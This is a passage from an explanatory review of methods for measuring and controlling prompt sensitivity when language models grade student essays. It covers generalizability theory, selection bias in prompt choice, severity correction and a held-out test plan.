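|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, approximately,

where the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector.

If the right-hand side is 0.1, a score with a 60% probability under one wording must have a probability between about 54% and 66% under the other. If it is 3, the probability could change by a factor of 20, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

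In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu had expected a good model to bring equivalent prompts closer together as it processed them, much as an image classifier groups pictures of the same object.

A high limit allows large changes in the output but does not prove that they occur. The approximation is also least reliable when the representations are far apart, which is where Liu and Chu most need it. To test the cause directly, they forced the two representations to match at one layer, and the outputs became more alike. This supports their account, although one would expect matching the representations to make the outputs more alike.

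The tests covered models with at most 4 billion parameters and used mainly multiple-choice questions. The account gives a reason equivalent prompts can produce different scores, but it does not predict whether a longer prompt will produce better or worse ones.

### Which explanations have evidence from essays

The severity explanation has the most direct support, because studies of student essays have measured changes in both severity and agreement. Trait splitting also has direct evidence, but the essay results conflict, depending on the model and on whether the aim is to score a trait or the whole essay.

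The evidence that reasoning narrows the distribution of scores comes from comparisons of AI-written answers. Research on long inputs and multiple instructions used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and writing constraints. The work on justifications used summaries and factual questions. The mathematical account has not been tested on grading.

The narrowing explanation would be among the easiest to test on essays. A researcher could have a model score the same human-marked essays with and without reasoning and record the probability it gives each possible score. The researcher could then rank the essays by their most likely score and by their mean score, weighted by those probabilities, and compare how well each ranking matches the human one. If narrowing is the cause, reasoning should worsen the ranking by mean score more than the ranking by most likely score.

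## Measuring how much of a score depends on the prompt

Generalizability theory is a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests marked by people, where a student's score depends partly on who marks the work and which questions are on the test. Researchers use it to estimate the error from each source separately, whereas older test theory combines all such error in a single term. They can then use these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters or more questions.

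The same method works for model graders. Kishore (2026) applies it in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for applied linguists. In Kishore's approach, scores should measure differences between the texts. The prompt, the model and the run are sources of error, because another researcher could reasonably have used a different prompt or model.

### Which prompts count as acceptable

The analysis needs a set of prompts that a researcher would accept as interchangeable. For Kishore, these prompts have the same rubric, scale and descriptions of the score levels. They may differ in features unrelated to the quality being judged, such as the order of the descriptions or the role given to the model. Two experts should confirm that the prompts are equivalent.

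A paraphrase that adds a criterion changes what is being scored. If one of four wordings also included an instruction to reward varied vocabulary, its scores would differ from the rest partly because of the extra criterion, and the analysis would count that difference as error. Nearly identical wordings make the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are.

A single faulty prompt can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models answer multiple-choice questions with four versions of the instructions. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to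 70%.

Researchers differ on which changes count as rewording the same prompt. Kishore lets the output format vary, while Messing keeps both the format and the amount of reasoning fixed. Choi and colleagues are stricter and treat even a reordered rubric as a new instrument. A broader definition will usually produce a larger prompt effect, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret without a list of the wordings used.

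### The variance equation

Kishore's equation breaks each score into a sum:

score = overall average + essay + prompt + model + (essay × prompt) + (essay × model) + (prompt × model) + (essay × prompt × model) + run

The prompt term is how much a wording raises or lowers all scores alike. The essay × prompt term is the extra amount by which it raises or lowers a particular essay's score, which can change the ranking. The model terms work the same way, and the run term contains repeat noise and anything left unexplained. Bellibatlu subtracted repeat noise to get one figure for the effect of wording, whereas this equation also separates the shift in all scores from the changes to individual essays.

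Each term has a variance, written V below. The generalizability coefficient compares the essay variance with the error that can change the ranking:

G = V(essay) / [V(essay) + V(essay × prompt)/p + V(essay × model)/m + V(essay × prompt × model)/(pm) + V(run)/(pmr)]

Here p is the number of wordings, m is the number of models, and r is the number of runs of each combination, with all the resulting scores averaged. Increasing r reduces only the last term.

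### A worked example with simulated scores

Kishore's data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model. In the example, 120 learners of English each write a short request to a professor for more time on an assignment. Three models each score every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four prompt wordings, which makes 7,200 scores.

| Source | Meaning | Variance | Share |
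|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (here, a short request) | Differences between the texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompt | Some wordings are harsher | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are harsher | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Essay × prompt | Wordings rank the texts differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Essay × model | Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | A wording's harshness depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
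| Essay × prompt × model | A wording's effect on the ranking depends on the model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | Repeat noise and unexplained variation | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Repeat runs of one wording with one model agree at about 0.93, which looks excellent. But when prompts and models also count as sources of error, the coefficient for a single score is much lower:

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

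This is roughly the correlation to expect between the scores of two graders that use different acceptable wordings and different models. Repeat runs agree more closely because they share a wording and a model, so any quirk in how that combination ranks the texts appears in every run and counts as agreement. Adding 0.052, 0.154 and 0.072 to the numerator gives 0.93.

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
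|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Running one combination of wording and model five times raises the coefficient only to 0.78, and even unlimited runs would not raise it above 0.80. Running two wordings once on each of two models raises it to 0.88 with four calls instead of five.

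A school that has settled on one model may only want to know how wording affects its scores. The ways that model differs from others in scoring particular essays then become part of what the school has chosen to measure, so the essay × model variance moves to the numerator and the coefficient for a single score rises to 0.84. Kishore accepts such figures only as evidence about these particular models, not about capable models in general.

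The variances also show how much one student's score could change with the wording of the prompt. With the model fixed, the four terms that involve the prompt add up to 0.186, so two wordings would typically give the same text scores about 0.6 points apart (the square root of twice 0.186), not counting any noise between repeated runs.

### When the level of the scores matters

The generalizability coefficient does not count differences in severity between prompts, because they do not change the ranking of essays. That is appropriate for choosing the ten best essays, but not for applying a pass mark, comparing model scores with a human average or comparing classes graded with different prompts. If the pass mark were 3 in the simulated data, the average score would be well below it with the harshest wording (2.47) and slightly above it with the most lenient (3.04).

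The dependability coefficient, in the last column of the table, is stricter because it adds the prompt, model and prompt × model variances to the error. For a single score, these variances add 0.139 to the error and lower the result from 0.74 to 0.67.

Both coefficients also depend on how much the essays differ. If the simulated texts had half the variance and the errors stayed the same, G would fall from 0.74 to 0.59, although the grader would be no worse. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with a related measure of consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and the answers were constructed so that the correct verdicts were known. The measure was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the low value did not indicate a poor grader.

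### How many wordings and runs an estimate needs

Four wordings are too few to estimate the prompt variance well. Kishore's estimate is 0.053, but its 95% interval runs from 0.016 to 0.996 because it rests on four averages, one for each wording. If the other variances stayed the same, the dependability of a single score would be 0.69 at the lower limit and 0.43 at the upper. The essay × prompt variance has a much narrower interval, from 0.041 to 0.068, because all 120 texts contribute to it. The generalizability coefficient is therefore estimated more precisely than the dependability coefficient. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases.

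Too few runs can make wording look more important than it is. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. As a control, they labelled identical prompts as if they were different wordings. With two runs of each, the usual calculation gave Qwen3.6-27B a prompt effect of 0.041 on their scale, though the true effect was zero. An estimate that corrects for disagreement between runs gave −0.005.

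The correction also showed that lowering the temperature can increase the effect of wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the variation between runs fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the effect of wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. This is because at temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely score, even if that score is only slightly more likely than another. The uncorrected estimate of the effect was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it didn't show the increase.

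### Shares of variance in real scores

Studies often find that the prompt alone accounts for little of the variance. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons with three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that added details from the rubric. The prompt accounted for 2% of the variance in the ratings' squared errors, where the error is the difference between the standardised rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned.

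Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, found a similarly small share.

| Study | What the shares divide up | Prompt alone | Model alone | Prompt × model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and Kim | Squared errors in ratings of lessons | 2% | 7% | 2%, plus 14% that also depends on the transcript |
| Messing | The average safety score of 141 AI replies | Under 0.5% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
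| *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* | Scores for answers, summaries, translations and mathematics | 1.2% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

The last column matters most to someone who uses only one model. A wording may make one model harsher and another more lenient, and averaging over models cancels these effects. In Hardy and Kim's data, the shares that involve the prompt in any way add up to about 24%. Each combination ran only once, so another 24% could be noise or a further interaction. The 2% is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 58%, because the study had only three prompts.

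Messing's percentages describe a benchmark average, in which most changes to individual replies cancel out, so they can't show how much one student's score depends on the wording. The small essay-level shares in Corsi and colleagues' factorial experiment have a similar limitation. Of the three studies in the table, only Messing's varied the wording alone, and none used essays.

Studies of learners' writing have examined sources of error other than the prompt. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), Song, Lee and Jiao had seven models and two trained human raters score 120 texts, made up of two stories and two emails from each of 30 learners of Chinese. Two models' scores correlated at 0.54 on average for stories and 0.65 for emails, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for the human raters. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5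 to o1, are now old, and the study did not vary the grading prompt. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which compared trained essay-scoring programs, did not vary it either.

Song and colleagues wanted to measure students' ability rather than the quality of single texts, so they also counted the essay question as a source of error. In the models' scores for emails, the variance from students doing better on one question than on another was 0.433, compared with 0.345 between students overall. A teacher who wants to judge how well a student writes may therefore learn more from a second essay than from a second wording of the grading prompt.

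### Averaging over several wordings

Averaging scores across wordings reduces the errors that differ from one wording to the next. In Kishore's example, the wording and the run together typically move a single score by 0.54 points. Averaging four wordings with one run each halves that to 0.27, but the model's own deviation from other models' scores, about 0.48 points, stays the same.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* reports a test on journal articles rather than essays. Models rated the research quality of 2,780 articles from 1 to 4, based on their titles and abstracts. The 58 prompts formed sets of close variants that, for example, replaced "score" with "rate", "grade" or "assess". For Gemma 3 27B, the study compared the average score from ten runs of one wording with the average from ten runs spread across a set.

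In all 15 sets with nearly complete data, mixing the wordings gave a higher rank correlation with the human scores than the typical single wording. The gains ranged from 0.009 to 0.050 and averaged 0.026. In 11 of the sets, the mixture also did at least as well as the best single wording. Mixing is therefore useful to someone who has no human scores to show which wording is best.

Five other models gained much more. For Llama 4 Scout, the correlation was 0.186 with the typical prompt and 0.446 when the study averaged the scores from all 58 prompts. However, this compares one call with 58, and averaging 58 runs of the same prompt might also have raised the correlation. The results for GPT-4.1-mini suggest that much of the gain did not come from the variety of wordings. Averaging across prompts raised its correlation from 0.400 to 0.523 when the study used the scores the model wrote, but only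 from 0.486 to 0.523 when the study used means weighted by the model's probabilities, which are already finer than whole numbers.

The gains are in ranking rather than accuracy, because Gemma gave most articles a 3 and never gave a 1, and averaging its scores could not correct that. One person supplied all the human scores, so the correlations measure agreement with that person's judgement.

Messing found that averaging ratings over five wordings and three models matched people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies in 72.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for a single model. When the models chose the better reply directly, the gain was only 1.3 percentage points. Both gains combine the effects of using more wordings and more models.

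### Biases that every wording shares

Averaging scores over wordings and models does not remove a bias toward an irrelevant feature if they all share it. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated data. For each standard deviation of text length, the model scores rise 0.23 points more than the human scores do. A request of 50 words instead of the average 31 therefore gains almost half a point, even in the average over four wordings and three models.

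The usual checks do not detect the bonus. The averaged scores correlate with the human average at 0.88, have a QWK of 0.72 with individual raters and differ from the human average by almost nothing. The generalizability coefficient rises, because a bonus that a text receives from every grader counts as a real difference between texts. The essay variance is 1.089 in the model scores and 0.871 in the human scores, and the bonus can account for almost all of this difference. With an essay variance of 0.871 and the same errors, the coefficient would be 0.69 instead of 0.74.

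Kishore finds a length bias by subtracting the human score from the model score for each text and testing whether the difference grows with length. This test can mislead if the model scores have a wider spread than the human scores, because the difference would then grow with anything related to quality. Including the human score in the analysis guards against this error.

Real graders need not have this bias, since the models' scores in Rangel and Davalos's study tracked essay length less closely than the human raters' scores did. But Hardy and Kim found signs of other shared biases when models rated lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their votes did not bring the ratings closer to how much students had learned. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often made the match with learning worse. However, learning gains are a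 noisy standard for judging a single lesson, and the experts' ratings were only weakly related to them.

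## Choosing a grading prompt and checking it on unseen essays

Published results offer limited help in choosing a grading prompt. Li and colleagues synthesized 65 studies and recorded QWK values for 38 of them, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. Results also varied widely within single studies, including one from 2023 in which the correlation with human scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.83, depending on the model. Li and colleagues had planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering (deliberately designing and testing prompts), but dropped this because studies often reported it unclearly or not at all.

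Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because some studies reported only their highest agreement, while others reported an average or a full range. Readers often can't tell whether a QWK of 0.75 came from the only prompt the researchers tried or from the best of thirty.

### Conclusions that depend on the settings

The choice of settings can also change what researchers conclude from a model's scores. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as identifying the stance of a tweet. None of the tasks was essay grading. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one they reached using human labels. The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and half the time for the smallest.

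Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among models and prompts. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variance that Baumann and colleagues could explain, but this does not mean prompts are harmless. The figure covers only whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was. The analysis also controlled for label accuracy, and prompts probably affect the conclusions mainly by changing that accuracy.

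A school that uses a model to compare essays from two teaching methods faces the same risk, because one wording may favour the style that one method teaches. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes fixing the settings even before the model to be used exists. In its test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on an earlier model did not produce one on the next eligible model.

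### The cost of picking a winner

Even an honest search for the best prompt makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 27 prompts are equally good, each with a true RMSE of 7 marks, and a university tests them all on 50 essays. The standard error of an RMSE is roughly the RMSE divided by √(2n), where n is the number of essays, which is 7/√100 = 0.7 marks here. Among 27 independent estimates, the lowest and highest are typically about four standard errors apart. The best and worst prompts would seem to differ by about 2.8 marks, and the winner's RMSE would look about 1.4 marks lower than it is.

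The true figures are smaller because all the prompts grade the same essays, and an essay that is hard to grade with one prompt is usually hard to grade with another. If the errors from any two prompts have correlation c, the gap is multiplied by about √(1 − c²). Corsi and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 between the errors of different models. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap falls to 1.2 marks and the winning prompt's false advantage falls to 0.6.

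The same arithmetic gives a chance range of about 0.9 marks for 27 equally good prompts with an RMSE of 9 on the 146 assignments in the factorial analysis. Chance could therefore explain all of GPT-5.4's 0.7-mark range, but Gemini's 3.3-mark range is far too wide to be due to chance alone.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on a calibration set and measure its accuracy on a held-out set. The held-out set is needed even though writing a prompt does not train the model on the essays. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from selecting the prompt, because the one with the highest score tends to be one that happened to suit those particular texts.

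Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias on tasks such as classifying questions and solving mathematics problems. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items when the fixed set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

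Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but with so few items, a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### Comparing a simple prompt with an elaborate one

Researchers often put more work into the elaborate prompt they hope will win than into the simple one they compare it with. When candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, Hu and Tang give the best of 4 an expected advantage of 1.03 standard errors and the best of 16 an expected advantage of 1.77. In the example above, a team that tried 16 elaborate prompts and one simple prompt on the same 50 essays would give the elaborate design a false lead of about half a mark. Both designs should therefore get the same number of drafts and the same calibration essays.

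Each design also needs several wordings. If, for example, QWK varies between wordings of the same design with a standard deviation of 0.03, testing one wording of each design gives the difference between the two designs a standard error of 0.042 from wording alone, however many essays the model scores. Averaging over four wordings of each design reduces this to 0.021.

The program should read replies to both prompts in the same way. Both prompts should specify the same score format and scale, and the rule for unreadable replies should be fixed in advance. If the elaborate prompt fails mostly on long, difficult essays and the program drops them, that prompt will look more accurate than it is. The simplest solution is to retry a failed call once, exclude the essay from both prompts' results if it fails again, and report how often this happens.

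A fair comparison of the two prompts also has to account for how severe each prompt's scores are. A constant correction is easy to apply, so it makes sense to correct each prompt's average score on the calibration set before comparing them.

The final comparison should be paired, meaning that both prompts are compared on the same essays. A common method is the bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 samples of essays from the held-out set, allowing repeats within each sample, and records the difference between the two prompts' QWK on each one. The middle 95% of these differences form the 95% confidence interval.

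Corsi and colleagues used this method to compare a weighted average of three models' marks with the best single model. The weighted average's QWK was 0.010 higher on 364 assignments from Manchester Metropolitan, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.055. On 106 assignments from Cambridge, the difference was −0.002, with an interval from −0.062 to 0.074. Gains of 0.02 or 0.03, which many prompt studies report, would be too small to detect with intervals this wide.

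Evaluators should decide before seeing the results how large a gain would justify a prompt's extra cost. In *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (Manakina and Bogdanov, 2026), grading four criteria in separate calls, with examples in the prompt, gave a mean absolute error of 0.85 on the nine-band IELTS scale and cost about $0.0011 per essay. A single call with examples gave an error of 1.0 and cost $0.0003. The difference in cost is trivial for a school but may matter to a company that grades millions of essays.

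The elaborate prompt is worth adopting if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and the simple prompt is enough if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the test is inconclusive, and the school can either mark more essays or keep the simple prompt.

### Correcting severity from a small sample

Kucia and colleagues, who recommend correcting severity, calculate how many human-scored essays are needed to detect the bias. They test sample sizes in steps of five, and the minimum is the smallest size for which a 95% bootstrap interval for the average bias excludes zero. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B. Each collection has two parts, and the table lists the minimum for the smaller part first.

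| Collection and trait | Bias, short prompt | Minimum essays | Bias, full rubric | Minimum essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | −0.39 | 20, 20 | −0.05 | 515, 1,460 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | −0.12 | 70, 85 | −0.55 | 10, 5 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | −0.48 | 10, 10 | −0.73 | 5, 5 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | −0.55 | 5, 10 | −0.67 | 5, 5 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | −0.74 | 5, 5 | −1.07 | 5, 5 |
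| ELLIPSE, conventions | −1.05 | 5, 5 | −1.03 | 5, 5 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 | 5, 5 | −0.95 | 5, 5 |
| DREsS, content | +0.18 | 95, 100 | +0.02 | 340, not reached |
| DREsS, organisation | −0.24 | 525, 25 | −0.40 | 155, 15 |
| DREsS, language | −0.50 | 20, 10 | −0.62 | 10, 5 |

These minimums show when a bias becomes detectable, which takes far fewer essays than measuring it well. Let b be the bias and s the standard deviation of the differences between model and human scores. The published minimums are close to

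n = (1.96 × s / b)²

For cohesion with the short prompt, s is about 0.57, so 85 essays give an estimated bias of −0.12 with a margin of error of 0.12. A school that drew its own sample of 85 would detect the bias only about half the time.

For grammar, s is about 0.63. Five essays are enough to show that the model is too harsh, but the correction could still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 points. Measuring the correction to within 0.1 points takes about 150 essays.

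Even a rough correction reduces the squared error on average whenever the bias is larger than the standard error of its estimate, s/√n. With 20 essays, the grammar bias is easily large enough, but correcting cohesion would add about as much error as it removed. Corsi and colleagues found no reliable improvement from correcting Gemini, the least biased model they tested.

Rounding can cancel a correction. If a model gives whole-number scores and the correction is 0.39, a 4 becomes 4.39 and rounds back to 4. The school has to keep the decimals or move its grade boundaries.

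If s was similar in both parts of DREsS, the two minimums for organisation, 525 and 25, mean that the model was about 0.06 points too harsh in the smaller part (classroom essays by undergraduates) but about 0.29 points too harsh in the larger part (several older collections combined). A correction estimated on one part would then not suit the other. Claude's severity was steadier across the three universities in the study by Corsi and colleagues, at −4.2, −3.4 and −3.7 marks, so a single correction of 3.9 marks worked reasonably well at all of them.

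### Automatic selection and rubric refinement

Software can automate much of the search for a prompt. Harada and colleagues had models rewrite rubrics, and a program kept each new version only if it raised QWK on 100 validation essays.

The program rejects any rubric that does worse on the validation essays, so the validation score can't fall, though the score on separate test essays can. On the test essays, refinement improved agreement for four of five models on the ASAP question, by as much as 0.47, but for only two of five on TOEFL11.

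In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on ten short-answer questions, not essays. Their program refined general instructions for writing rubrics, and a small Qwen model then followed the instructions to write a rubric and scored the answers with it. They tried three different starting instructions for each question and kept 20% of the answers for testing. The refined instructions gave a higher QWK on the test answers than the starting ones in 27 of the 30 runs.

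However, the starting instructions were a weak baseline and often did worse than no rubric. The refined instructions beat no rubric in 24 of the 30 runs and the expert rubric in 21. Wang and colleagues also report that at least one refined version had the highest QWK on nine of the ten questions, but this comparison favours refinement because it picks the best of three versions by their test scores.

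Both runs that lowered QWK were on a question that required an overall judgement of a student's critical stance. In one, the refined rubric turned this judgement into a count of required elements. The number of answers that the model scored 1 and people scored 0 fell from 51 to 9, but the number that the model scored 0 and people scored 1 rose from 11 to 82. Holistic essay scoring also depends on overall judgement, so the same failure could occur there.

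Instructions refined on one essay question were less useful on others. When moved to a new question, they beat the unrefined instructions in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the starting instruction, but matched instructions refined on that question in only 3% to 27%. A school should therefore test refined instructions again before using them for a new essay question.

Manakina and Bogdanov chose among four prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a bandit algorithm, which tries several prompts and gradually sends more essays to the one that is doing best. It picked the same prompt as an exhaustive search with 78.4% fewer calls, partly because it graded 500 essays and the exhaustive search graded 787. An exhaustive search on 500 essays would have taken 5,000 calls, so the reduction with the same number of essays is about 66%.

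The algorithm also needs a human score for every essay it learns from. It reduced the cost of the model's calls from about $1.40 to $0.40, a small saving compared with the cost of marking 500 essays by hand. The paper describes no held-out set, so the accuracy of the chosen prompt on new essays is unknown.

### A test plan with 200 held-out essays

Suppose a school wants to know whether an elaborate prompt is worth using instead of a simple one, on a scale of 1 to 6. It could proceed as follows:

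1. Collect 350 essays that represent the students and essay questions the grader will handle. Two people mark each essay without seeing each other's scores or the model's.
2. Set aside 200 of them as the held-out set and use the other 150 for calibration. All essays by the same student go into the same set.
3. Draft and revise both designs on the calibration set, with equal effort. Keep four wordings of each, and have two colleagues confirm that the four ask for the same judgement.
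4. Estimate a severity correction for each wording and model on the calibration set.
5. Write down the models, settings, smallest worthwhile gain, rule for unreadable replies and the exact combination the school will use if each design wins.
6. Score every held-out essay with all eight wordings on two models, twice each. This takes 200 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 6,400 calls.

The 6,400 scores would cost between $1 and $7 at the prices Manakina and Bogdanov estimated. A leading model would cost more, but the human marking would probably still be the main expense. Marking the 200 held-out essays twice would take about 67 hours at ten minutes per essay.

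The second run measures how much scores vary when the same model grades the same essay with the same prompt. Keeping the two human scores separate shows how closely people agree on these essays. Two models are too few to estimate how much models differ in general, so a generalizability analysis should treat them as the only models of interest.

The school should report at least four results. The margins in the table assume that model and human scores have a rank correlation of about 0.6 and that the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Llama 3.1 70B's results on ASAP 2.0 imply roughly these values.

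| Result | What to calculate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Rank correlation with the average human score, for every wording and model | ±0.09 |
| Severity | Average difference from the human score, overall and at each score level | ±0.11 points overall |
| Grade changes | Share of essays whose grade changes with the wording, next to the share that changes on a rerun | ±4 percentage points for a share of 10% |
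| Subgroups | Average difference from the human score in each group of students | ±0.26 points for the gap between groups of 50 and 150 |

Severity needs to be broken down by score level because of score compression. In Corsi and colleagues' held-out results, the three models' combined marks were on average 11.6 too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too low for First-class work.

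Subgroup comparisons should match essays by human score, because a model that compresses the scale will otherwise seem to under-mark any group with many strong writers, even if it treats equally good essays alike. Second-language writers should be checked separately, because Corsi and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to more complex sentences, while human marks showed no such relationship. With only 50 students in a group, the test would miss a bias of a tenth or even a fifth of a point.

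The held-out set is a clean test only once. If the school revises a prompt after seeing the results, those 200 essays become calibration essays, and the school needs new ones for the next check.

A grading prompt needs a new test whenever the model, rubric, essay question, student population or program for sending the essays changes, even if the prompt itself stays the same. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for a new test. Corsi and colleagues found that the average error at Manchester Metropolitan was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge, and differences in how many students received each grade explained only 0.4 of those marks.

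Developers can also update a model without notice. To catch this, the school can rescore 50 of the essays every month with the same prompt and compare the new scores with the old ones. This needs no further human marking unless the scores have changed by more than they did between the two original runs.
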